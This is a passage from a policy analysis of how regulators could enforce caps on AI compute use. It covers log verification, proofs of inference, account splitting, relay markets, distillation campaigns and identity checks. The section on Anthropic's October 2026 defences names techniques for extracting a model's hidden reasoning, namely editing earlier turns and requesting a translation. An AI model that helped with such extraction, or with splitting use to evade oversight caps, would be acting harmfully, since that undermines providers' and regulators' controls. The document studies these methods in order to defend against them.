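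4. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds what honest differences in hardware produce.

In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify a provider that had secretly reduced the model's parameters to 4 bits. When the provider and auditor used different chips, it had trouble detecting a slight change in how randomly one model chose its words, but such a change hardly affects compute.

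For compute accounting, the test confirms which model did the work and whether the logged reasoning is real. Invented reasoning would differ greatly from what the model would write. If the provider deleted thousands of reasoning tokens from the record, the logged answer would probably no longer match what the model would write directly after the prompt.

The provider must commit to its log before it learns which requests the auditor will pick. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference across many independent computers, draws its samples at random only after every computer has committed to its results. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, then

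chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting false entries that make up 0.1% of the records, however much traffic there is. If a request averages 5,000 tokens, the sample contains 16 million tokens. Processing them on the example model takes 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over two chip-hours at 40% utilisation, compared with the 240,000 chip-hours that the provider's 10,000 chips run each day. The auditor should give long requests a greater chance of selection, because otherwise a provider could falsify a few very long ones.

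Access is a harder problem than cost. The auditor needs the model's parameters, which are among a closed provider's most valuable secrets, and a computer that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order".

A sample from the log also can't include a request that the provider never logged. Cankaya and colleagues propose to catch such requests with devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each device would hash the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the regulator. The regulator would pick hashes at random, and the provider would have to produce the matching requests and re-run them in a secure facility. An unlogged request would leave a hash that the provider couldn't match. Optical splitters would let both the regulator and the provider monitor the device, so neither would have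 to trust the other's processors. The design still needs a working prototype, which Cankaya and colleagues expect would take a small team of engineers a few months.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters. The provider first publishes a commitment to the parameters, a short code that ties it to those exact values. It then expresses the inference as a set of equations and generates a proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, without trusting a chipmaker or having a copy of the model.

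Generating the proof is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. It also uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very large ones, which AI chips do slowly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compiled the reported costs:

| System | Model | Time to prove one token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | One A100 chip |
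| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds | Server without AI chips |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds | One H100 chip |

Proving a trillion tokens a day would take about 4.5 million A100s at zkLLM's speed, or about 218,000 H100s at Attestable's. The H100 figure is more than 20 times the number of chips the provider in the example uses to serve its customers.

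Proving a sample is much more practical. Attestable's system could prove the 16 million tokens in the auditor's sample in about 84 chip-hours, or perhaps a few hundred for a larger model. That is far more than re-running them would take, but a tiny part of the provider's 240,000 chip-hours a day. The provider could also keep its model's parameters secret. The regulator would still need another way to find unlogged requests.

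Some proofs save computing time by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. The partial proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's.

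### Ordinary audits and certificates

Large technology companies already pay outside firms to examine their systems. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add any of availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and for a Type 2 report it also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 confirms that a company has a system for managing risks to its information.

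These examinations can show that few employees have access to the billing database and that someone reviews changes to it. They do not normally recount a month's tokens or search for unlogged requests. Processing integrity comes closest to covering this, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even then, the accountants test the company's controls and don't certify the token total.

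Financial auditors test totals by tracing a sample of sales to invoices and payments. But they look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and they usually worry more about overstated revenue than about omitted sales. A regulator could learn more from an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client specifies the tests and the accounting firm reports the results. The four-step comparison of records would fit this format.

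### What keeping request records costs in privacy

Comparing records and checking capacity require only counts, times and account names. A company can collect this data without storing what people write. One service in PayPal's gateway, for example, calculates usage statistics from a copy of the traffic and doesn't keep the text. The data can still be sensitive, since it may reveal when an employee works or how heavily a company relies on a particular model.

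Re-running a request requires the full prompt, reasoning and reply. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology. But compulsory retention has precedents. Heim and colleagues note that some governments already make communications companies keep records of customers' activities for a set time.

Storage costs are not a good reason to delete the text quickly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would need at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of this volume is message overhead, because they assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. At three bytes per token, the 1.3 trillion tokens a day in the example would fill 1.4 petabytes a year, or 50 disks costing about €25,000.

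Privacy is a better reason for a short retention limit, since any text the provider keeps can be stolen or obtained by courts and the police. The regulator could draw its sample within a few days, and the provider could delete the remaining text soon afterwards and keep only the counts and hashes.

The hashes could also reveal the replies. If each one covered a single token in a standard message, the regulator could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and read the replies by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 messages together, which leaves too many combinations to guess.

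## Splitting use across keys, accounts and providers

The checks described so far establish how much each account used, but not which accounts belong to the same customer. A model provider can therefore miss its heaviest user even if its records are complete, honest and backed by evidence from its hardware. A user can try to exceed a cap through account splitting, which means spreading activity over many keys, accounts or providers so that each stays under its limit.

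### Four cases and the total that catches each

Suppose a law allows each customer a billion tokens a month, and a company wants five billion.

The company could create five API keys in one account and use a billion tokens on each. This won't get around a cap on the whole organisation, because the provider already adds up usage across all its keys for billing. It can work inside the customer's own gateway, where a person's budget may not cover all their use, as with LiteLLM's team keys. A regulator should therefore ignore caps on keys and look at the organisation's total.

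If the company opens five accounts at the same provider, each has its own bill and its own limit. The provider meters each account correctly and could easily add the five totals if it knew that one company controlled the accounts. Having several accounts is common and usually innocent. Subsidiaries sign separate contracts, and a team may start on a manager's credit card before the company has an agreement. The company's total should also include any use of the provider's models that it buys through a cloud provider.

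The company could also buy a billion tokens from each of five providers. Each provider's records would be accurate and would show a customer within the law. Only an outside body, such as the regulator or a shared clearing house, could find the true total. It would need a common identifier for the customer and a common unit, because the compute used per token depends on the model. A gateway, a cloud and a model provider may also each report the same request, so the body would need to prevent double counting by counting each request only where the chips ran.

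A relay is a service that resells model access by passing its customers' requests through accounts it controls. If the company buys its five billion tokens from a relay, it needs no account with any provider. Adding up usage across the relay's accounts gives only a combined total for everyone who uses the relay. The regulator would need a breakdown by end user, which only the relay has.

| Case | What the model provider sees | Total that would catch it | Who could compute it |
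|---|---|---|---|
| Many keys, one account | One customer with the correct total | All keys in the organisation | The provider, which already does |
| Many accounts, one provider | Several smaller customers | All accounts under common control, including those bought through clouds | The provider, if it can link them |
| Many providers | One law-abiding customer at each | All providers, in a common unit | A regulator or clearing house |
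| Relay | The relay's accounts | Each end user's share of the relay's traffic | The relay |

### When splitting pays

If each account has a cap of B tokens a month and a customer wants U tokens, then

accounts needed = U ÷ B, rounded up

Let v be what a token is worth to the customer after paying for it, and c the cost of running one more account, including the effort and the risk of losing it. Splitting pays as long as

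v × B > c

If each account is capped at 10 million tokens a month, a customer would need five accounts to complete one of AISI's 14-hour cybersecurity tasks within a month, using the usual 50 million tokens. If the finished work is worth $1,000 and tokens cost $10 per million, the customer gains $500 before paying for the accounts, or $100 per account. Splitting is profitable if each extra account costs less than $100. Under a cap of 1 million tokens, the customer would need 50 accounts and would gain only $10 per account.

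A lower cap therefore discourages splitting, but it also stops more ordinary users. The alternative is to raise c, which is the main purpose of identity checks.

Today's commercial caps give honest customers little reason to split their use across accounts. An OpenAI customer can qualify for a $200,000 monthly cap by buying $500 of credit, while matching that cap with $500-a-month accounts would take 400 of them. People who split their use today are more likely to be customers the provider would refuse, or who expect it to close their accounts. A legal cap that customers couldn't raise by paying would give ordinary companies a reason to split too.

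Low rate limits on each account don't prevent a large total either. Suppose a provider held new accounts to 30,000 input tokens a minute and allowed its top tier 10 million. Then 24,000 new accounts, about as many as Anthropic found in one set of cases described below, could together reach

24,000 × 30,000 = 720 million input tokens a minute

That is 72 times the top tier. Anthropic's published limits are now higher, at 500,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest set of rates and 4 million for its highest. At those limits, the same number of accounts could in theory send 12 billion tokens a minute, 3,000 times the highest published rate. In practice, the provider would run short of capacity first, because that much traffic on a model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy about 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

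Reporting thresholds have a similar weakness. If providers report only accounts that use more than R tokens a month, someone with n accounts can use up to n × R tokens a month without being reported. With a threshold of 100 million tokens and 24,000 accounts, that comes to 2.4 trillion tokens, or 12 days of PayPal's traffic. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need information about customers below a threshold, to find those who are splitting up their work. A regulator could set the reporting threshold well below the cap, but the reports would then cover many more law-abiding customers.

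### Structuring in banking

Banks have dealt with a similar tactic, called structuring, for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers bring in $9,000 at a time to avoid the report. Heim and colleagues expect that as incentives to avoid oversight grow, AI developers will try the same thing with compute.

Under US law, a bank must treat several cash deposits on the same day as one transaction if it knows they are for the same person. Breaking up a transaction to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the customer earned the money legally.

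Applying the first rule to AI would mean adding up a customer's use across accounts before comparing the total with the cap. The second would make it an offence to divide AI use to avoid a cap, whatever the customer did with the tokens. That offence would have to depend on intent, because many companies, including PayPal, use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

Split AI use is probably harder to trace than split cash deposits. Someone who splits a large sum into small deposits usually has to recombine the money before making a large purchase, and a bank can see the account where this happens. A customer who splits AI use combines the model's replies on their own computers, where no provider can see it happen.

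The reward for splitting is also different. A bank would accept a $50,000 deposit and report it, so a customer who splits it into smaller ones gains only secrecy. Splitting use to get around a usage cap gets the customer more tokens than the cap allows.

### Whether evasion would take ten providers

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a frontier training run across compute providers to stay under a legal threshold would be very hard in practice. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the compute used to train today's largest models, a developer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten providers to avoid notice. Finding that many providers with enough chips would be difficult, and using them all without detection would be even harder.

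The number follows from the size of the run:

providers needed > training compute ÷ threshold

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be split across more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each one. Each provider would have to supply close to 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Few companies could rent out that many chips to one customer, so the argument is strong for runs of this size.

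Finding enough providers is easier for a developer who needs only a little more compute than the threshold. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take four providers. A low threshold also makes it easy to find a provider for each piece. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Each run would need only about four H100s for 90 days. Finding enough providers is therefore hard mostly because the threshold is high.

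Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing, as well as the total. A developer could keep its total at each provider low by training for nine days at each of ten providers in turn. Each provider would supply only a tenth of the compute, but would see the customer running at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, fast enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The rate is less revealing if the developer uses all ten providers at the same time, because each then sees only a tenth of it.

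Dividing a training run also reduces performance, because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results, but this obstacle is shrinking. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes, and divided runs are likely to be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training on many small, scattered groups of chips and found it feasible, although efficiency falls and the cost rises steeply as runs approach 10²⁶ FLOP.

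API calls hardly have this problem. Each request normally contains everything the model needs to answer it, so the answer doesn't depend on which account sent it. A user who wants a hundred independent attempts at a task can spread them across a hundred accounts and get equally good results as from one account.

The main technical drawback of splitting use is lost caching. Providers generally keep each customer's cache separate, so if a coding agent switched accounts mid-task, the provider would charge the new account full price for the whole history. At the prices used earlier, a request that costs 8.5 cents with 100,000 cached tokens would cost about 54 cents without the cache. Separate tasks share much less text, so dividing them between accounts adds little to the bill.

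The shortage of large compute providers doesn't protect an inference cap either. Heim and colleagues' argument about this shortage concerns training, and it doesn't carry over to inference because an API customer doesn't have to find 38,000 chips. The provider already runs them for all its customers, so one customer can get ten times the cap by opening ten accounts, all at the same company.

A usage cap would be more effective if each provider could reliably add up a customer's accounts. A customer could then use no more than the cap at each provider, and only a few companies develop the most capable models. With five such providers, a customer could use at most five times the cap. The limit would be much looser for open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. For frontier models, though, linking accounts within each provider would probably achieve more than sharing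 totals between providers.

### Distillation campaigns

The largest known examples of account splitting come from distillation. Providers of closed models generally forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to train on Claude's outputs has two reasons to hide its identity.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but use was uneven. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and if that means fewer than a thousand, each averaged more than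 3,400 exchanges.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story based on the letter (Freifeld, 2026). Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day over those 45 days. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

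Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, raised the Alibaba figure to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and described further campaigns. The last column of this table divides Anthropic's figures to show how busy an average account was:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
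| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |

Most of these averages look unremarkable for a single account. An agent may call the model many times to complete one task. At eight calls per task, 26 exchanges amount to about three tasks, which a programmer could easily assign in a morning. Even at Alibaba's peak, the average account sent only one request every 100 seconds. At that rate, an account would exceed a limit of 30,000 input tokens a minute only if its requests averaged more than 50,000 input tokens. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than average, but caps on individual accounts would have done little to limit most of this traffic.

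The accounts nevertheless behaved like a single customer. Anthropic observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. This replacement may explain why the June letter gives a total of almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives a peak of just over 3,500. The letter covers six weeks, and the smaller figure seems to include only accounts active at the same time.

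Anthropic's June letter gave the number of exchanges, 28.8 million, so the compute they used is uncertain. At 5,000 tokens each, they would total 144 billion tokens, less than PayPal's gateway handles in a day. If long coding sessions pushed the average to 50,000, the total would be 1.44 trillion, or about a week of PayPal's traffic, and PayPal would still use more than six times as much over the 45 days the exchanges spanned. A regulator who linked all 25,000 accounts would therefore see one fairly large customer, which would stand out among individuals but not among big companies.

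Some campaigns are too small to need splitting. The legal publication Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini of 100,000 queries. At 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the queries would cost about $5,000, well within the monthly cap of one account in Google's top tier.

All the figures for accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic, which also identified the companies responsible and says it is highly confident in that judgement. Anthropic competes with those companies, and its February article uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports. The US government broadly supports Anthropic's account. Lawfare quotes a White House memo that refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba,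 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. The government may have relied partly on what the AI companies told it, so its support isn't necessarily independent.

According to the agencies' advisory, the Chinese companies sent requests through model providers' own APIs, clouds, aggregators that offer many companies' models, and relays. They also took outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so no single provider could have seen a whole campaign. The agencies therefore recommend comparing activity across model providers, clouds and aggregators. A regulator enforcing a usage cap would need to make similar comparisons.

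### The relay market

Chinese developers call relays "transfer stations". *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports measurements of them by Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic. Team Cymru found 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them. Closing one host's relays would therefore leave most of the market in place.

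These figures are useful because they don't come from an AI company. But they count servers, and a server may have one customer or thousands. Team Cymru also measured traffic at a group of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days in August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than 7 terabytes from them.

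Data volume is a poor substitute for a token count. Seven terabytes would hold 35 billion tokens if each token travelled in its own 200-byte message, but 1.75 trillion as plain text at about four bytes per token. Some of the traffic may also have been images or files.

Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API and uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru considers this consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't confirm distillation because it couldn't read the requests. Ordinary coding agents might produce a similar ratio, since the coding request priced earlier had 102,000 input tokens and only 1,000 output tokens.

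Relay customers include people with no connection to an AI company. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes part of the demand to researchers and students who live where providers don't offer access or who can't afford the official price. The trade is also poorly hidden. An occupant of one Beijing office building, quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models.

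A relay makes splitting cheaper for these customers because it runs the accounts and spreads the cost over everyone it serves. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found relays charging as little as 10% of the official price. A customer who uses a relay to exceed a legal cap can therefore pay less than one who obeys it.

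Such discounts also make spending a misleading measure of compute. At a tenth of the official price, $100 buys $1,000 worth of tokens. Some relays also secretly substitute a different model for the one the customer paid for. An auditor relying on the customer's receipts would then get both the number of tokens and the compute per token wrong.

These relays may well keep the records a regulator would want. Almost all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, and the latest version of the newer one includes user management and billing for each user. Such a relay is technically a gateway, with a meter much like the one a law-abiding company would run. But its operator is breaking the model provider's rules, and so has a strong reason to keep the records private.

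Without those records, the provider can't tell how much of a relay's traffic comes from each customer. Anthropic's February article describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic reported that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One account can therefore serve several companies, each of which uses thousands of accounts. Capping the whole network would limit its total use without showing how much any one company had used, and it would cut off the students along with the developers.

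Model companies can also act as relays. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests to Claude from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If both companies reported their usage to a regulator, the same request could appear twice, once as Kimi tokens under the customer's name and once as Claude tokens under a false name. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company. If so, a company under suspicion would hold the only record of the end users.

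A buyer can also obtain a model's outputs without sending it any requests. According to Anthropic, some relays save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors for distillation. Other people used the tokens in those transcripts, so even a perfect count of SenseTime's own requests would not include them.

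## Tying many accounts to one customer

To apply one cap to a customer with many accounts, a provider must trace each API key to an account, the account to an organisation, and the organisation to the people who control it.

### From a key to an owner

| Link | Usual evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Key to account | The provider's record of which account created the key | Someone else steals or borrows the key |
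| Account to organisation | Contract, payment details, company email address, membership of a cloud organisation | An employee signs up with a personal card, or the customer gives a false name |
| Organisation to registered company | Proof of incorporation, tax number, company register | The company exists only on paper |
| Company to controlling owner | Ownership records and identity documents | A stand-in signs for the real owner |

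A provider can tell from its own records which account a key belongs to, but not who is using it. Anthropic describes criminals who obtained a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Under a usage budget, that use would have counted against the company whose key it was.

Large customers often link their accounts to their organisation themselves. On several recent models, only the account that created an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, or a linked account, can use that record. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company automatically links accounts that share a parent organisation on its own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's. An honest company benefits from grouping its accounts this way, while one that is splitting its use would keep them separate, at a small disadvantage. If one account took over another's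 task halfway through, it would lose the earlier reasoning and probably use more tokens.

Ownership is the hardest link to establish. Under the US definition, a company's beneficial owners are the people who substantially control it or own at least 25% of it. If five partners hold 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, and an investigator has to work out who substantially controls the company.

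### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Banks must establish who their customers are and who controls them, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place a similar duty on companies that rent out AI chips.

The duty would apply only to customers above a threshold of total compute. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. They also suggested revising the threshold regularly. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

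For each company, the provider would record its name, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check these details against official registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also record each decision to provide or refuse compute above the threshold.

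The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on the US Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology), companies with unexplained funding, and customers requesting far more compute than today's leading models need.

Egan and Heim would also make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. They think providers' existing fraud checks probably do this already, though Anthropic's later experience with thousands of false accounts suggests such checks can take weeks or months to work. They hoped a US rule requiring companies to name their owners from January 2024 would help with shell companies, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

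Banking also shows that a legal duty achieves little without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid them.

### Applying the checks to API customers

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for a few very large customers and excluded inference. An order above their threshold costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves talks with a sales team, which gives the provider a chance to ask for documents. They also expect nearly all customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so few would trigger a warning without later crossing the threshold.

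Neither condition holds for an API. A customer can start with $5 of credit and never speak to anyone. Customers' usage probably also ranges continuously from that of hobbyists to that of companies the size of PayPal, so many customers would fall just below any threshold. Keeping the threshold at the level of a frontier training run would avoid this problem, but almost no customers would be checked, since even PayPal would take years to reach it.

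Full checks on everyone would be expensive. Suppose a provider has 10 million API accounts and each check takes an hour of staff time. At 2,000 working hours a year, the provider would need

10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,000 full-time staff for a year

Checking only the busiest 1% of accounts would take 50 staff, but it would miss a customer who splits their use across thousands of small accounts.

A tiered scheme is the obvious compromise. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and detailed ones above the threshold. For an API, every account might need a payment method in a verified name, larger accounts an identity document, and the largest a full ownership check. The light check has to make the thousandth account about as hard to open as the first, but it doesn't have to establish who owns a company. This would make it harder to split usage across many accounts, though it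 would not stop someone who pays a thousand people to lend their names.

Providers have so far checked identities selectively. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often came through these routes. On a support page reproduced in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, Anthropic says it is introducing identity verification "for a few use cases".

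### Linking accounts after sign-up

Once accounts are in use, a provider can look for signs that the same people run several of them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. In other campaigns, IP addresses and other request metadata helped connect accounts. Providers can also compare the requests themselves. A prompt for a data-analysis expert looks ordinary on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest.

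No single clue is conclusive, so a provider has to combine several. If the clues are independent, the calculation is

odds of a shared owner = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × …

The strength of a clue is how many times more common it is among pairs of accounts with the same owner than among pairs with different owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that two random accounts share an owner are one to a million. A shared payment card has a strength of 100,000, a shared network 50 and matching working hours 10. Multiplying the starting odds by all three strengths gives odds of 50 to 1, or a 98% chance that the accounts have the same owner. Without the card, the odds are only about 1 to 2,000.

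Clues that two accounts belong to the same customer are often not independent. Two strangers in a shared office may use the same network and work the same hours simply because they share a workplace, so multiplying the strengths of those two clues overstates the evidence. If the accounts' shared owner turns out to be a relay, its customers remain unknown.

Comparing every pair of accounts can also produce many false links. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a method that wrongly linked only one pair in a billion would still create 50,000 false links. A provider can reduce this number by comparing only accounts that already share something unusual, such as a payment card, but it will then miss careful operators whose accounts share nothing like that.

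### How many innocent accounts a detector would flag

Suppose the same provider has 10 million accounts, and 25,000 of them belong to a coordinated network, about as many as Anthropic linked to Alibaba in its June letter. The provider uses a detector that catches 90% of accounts in such networks. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags.

| Accounts in the network | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
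|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | 22,500 | 99,750 | 18% |
| 25,000 | 0.1% | 22,500 | 9,975 | 69% |
| 25,000 | 0.01% | 22,500 | about 1,000 | 96% |
| 273 | 0.1% | 246 | about 10,000 | 2% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Even at 0.1%, the detector would be nearly useless against a network of 273 accounts, the size of the Zhipu campaign that Anthropic described. If the provider ran the detector monthly at that rate and its mistakes were random, it would flag about 119,000 innocent accounts at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, so the total would be lower but the burden on those customers would be heavier.

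The harm from a mistaken link depends on how the provider responds. Asking a flagged customer for a document takes most innocent people a few minutes, while a ban can stop a business from working. The agencies' advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would leave an innocent customer with worse answers and no reason to appeal. A provider that only wants to add up usage can choose the mildest response, because a mistaken link matters little until the combined total passes the cap.

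Real figures on mistakes are scarce. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. For the first half of the year, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

The overturned bans are about 0.1% of all bans, but this may understate the error rate, because many people who lose an account wrongly may never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those Anthropic reviewed, about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

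### Anthropic's results from October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. This is the most striking result any provider has published against networks of false accounts. However, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), says the reduction was in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which is a narrower measure than the networks' use of the model.

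A model's reasoning is especially valuable for training another model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's post, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but distillers can still learn a lot from summaries.

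The defences have three layers:

1. Restrictions on access to reasoning. On several models, API accounts created since 31 August 2026 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common trick for getting Claude to print its hidden reasoning. On the newest models, the restriction covers every API account.
2. Filters that detect attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language.
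3. Penalties for persistence. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic again charges for requests that its most accurate filters block.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. Fast bans can force operators who split their usage to open many more accounts. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, about 3,500 accounts each sent an average of about 860 exchanges a day, or 72 every two hours. If every account had lasted only two hours, the operators would have needed about 42,000 accounts to reach the same daily total.

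The 90% to 99% figure combines all these measures, so it doesn't show how much account checks contributed. Most don't depend on knowing who the customer is. The filters examine requests, and the editing restriction originally depended on when an account was created, because abuse was concentrated among new accounts. The result is good evidence that a provider can protect its most valuable output from customers it can't identify, but weak evidence that it can find all of one customer's accounts.

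The figure also doesn't measure compute, because a distiller who gets the answer but not the reasoning uses just as much. Anthropic can measure only the distillers it has noticed, and some may have moved elsewhere. It warns that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences.

The defences also burden Anthropic and its customers. 许 reports that the company gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens (two trillion would be ten days of PayPal's traffic). Some developers had to rewrite software that edits earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. Anthropic puts the filters' false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked each day and would still be charged for them.

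### Sharing between providers

A provider can't see what its customers do elsewhere, so companies have begun to share information. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, partners that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety, is a natural place for such exchanges. Another company can use an indicator, such as a suspicious internet address, to find an attacker without learning how much the attacker has used. But enforcing a cap across providers requires usage totals, which are commercially sensitive. A provider that learned its rivals' totals would know which of their customers were worth poaching. A forum of large developers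 would also leave out many of the aggregators and smaller hosts that a customer splitting its usage could turn to.

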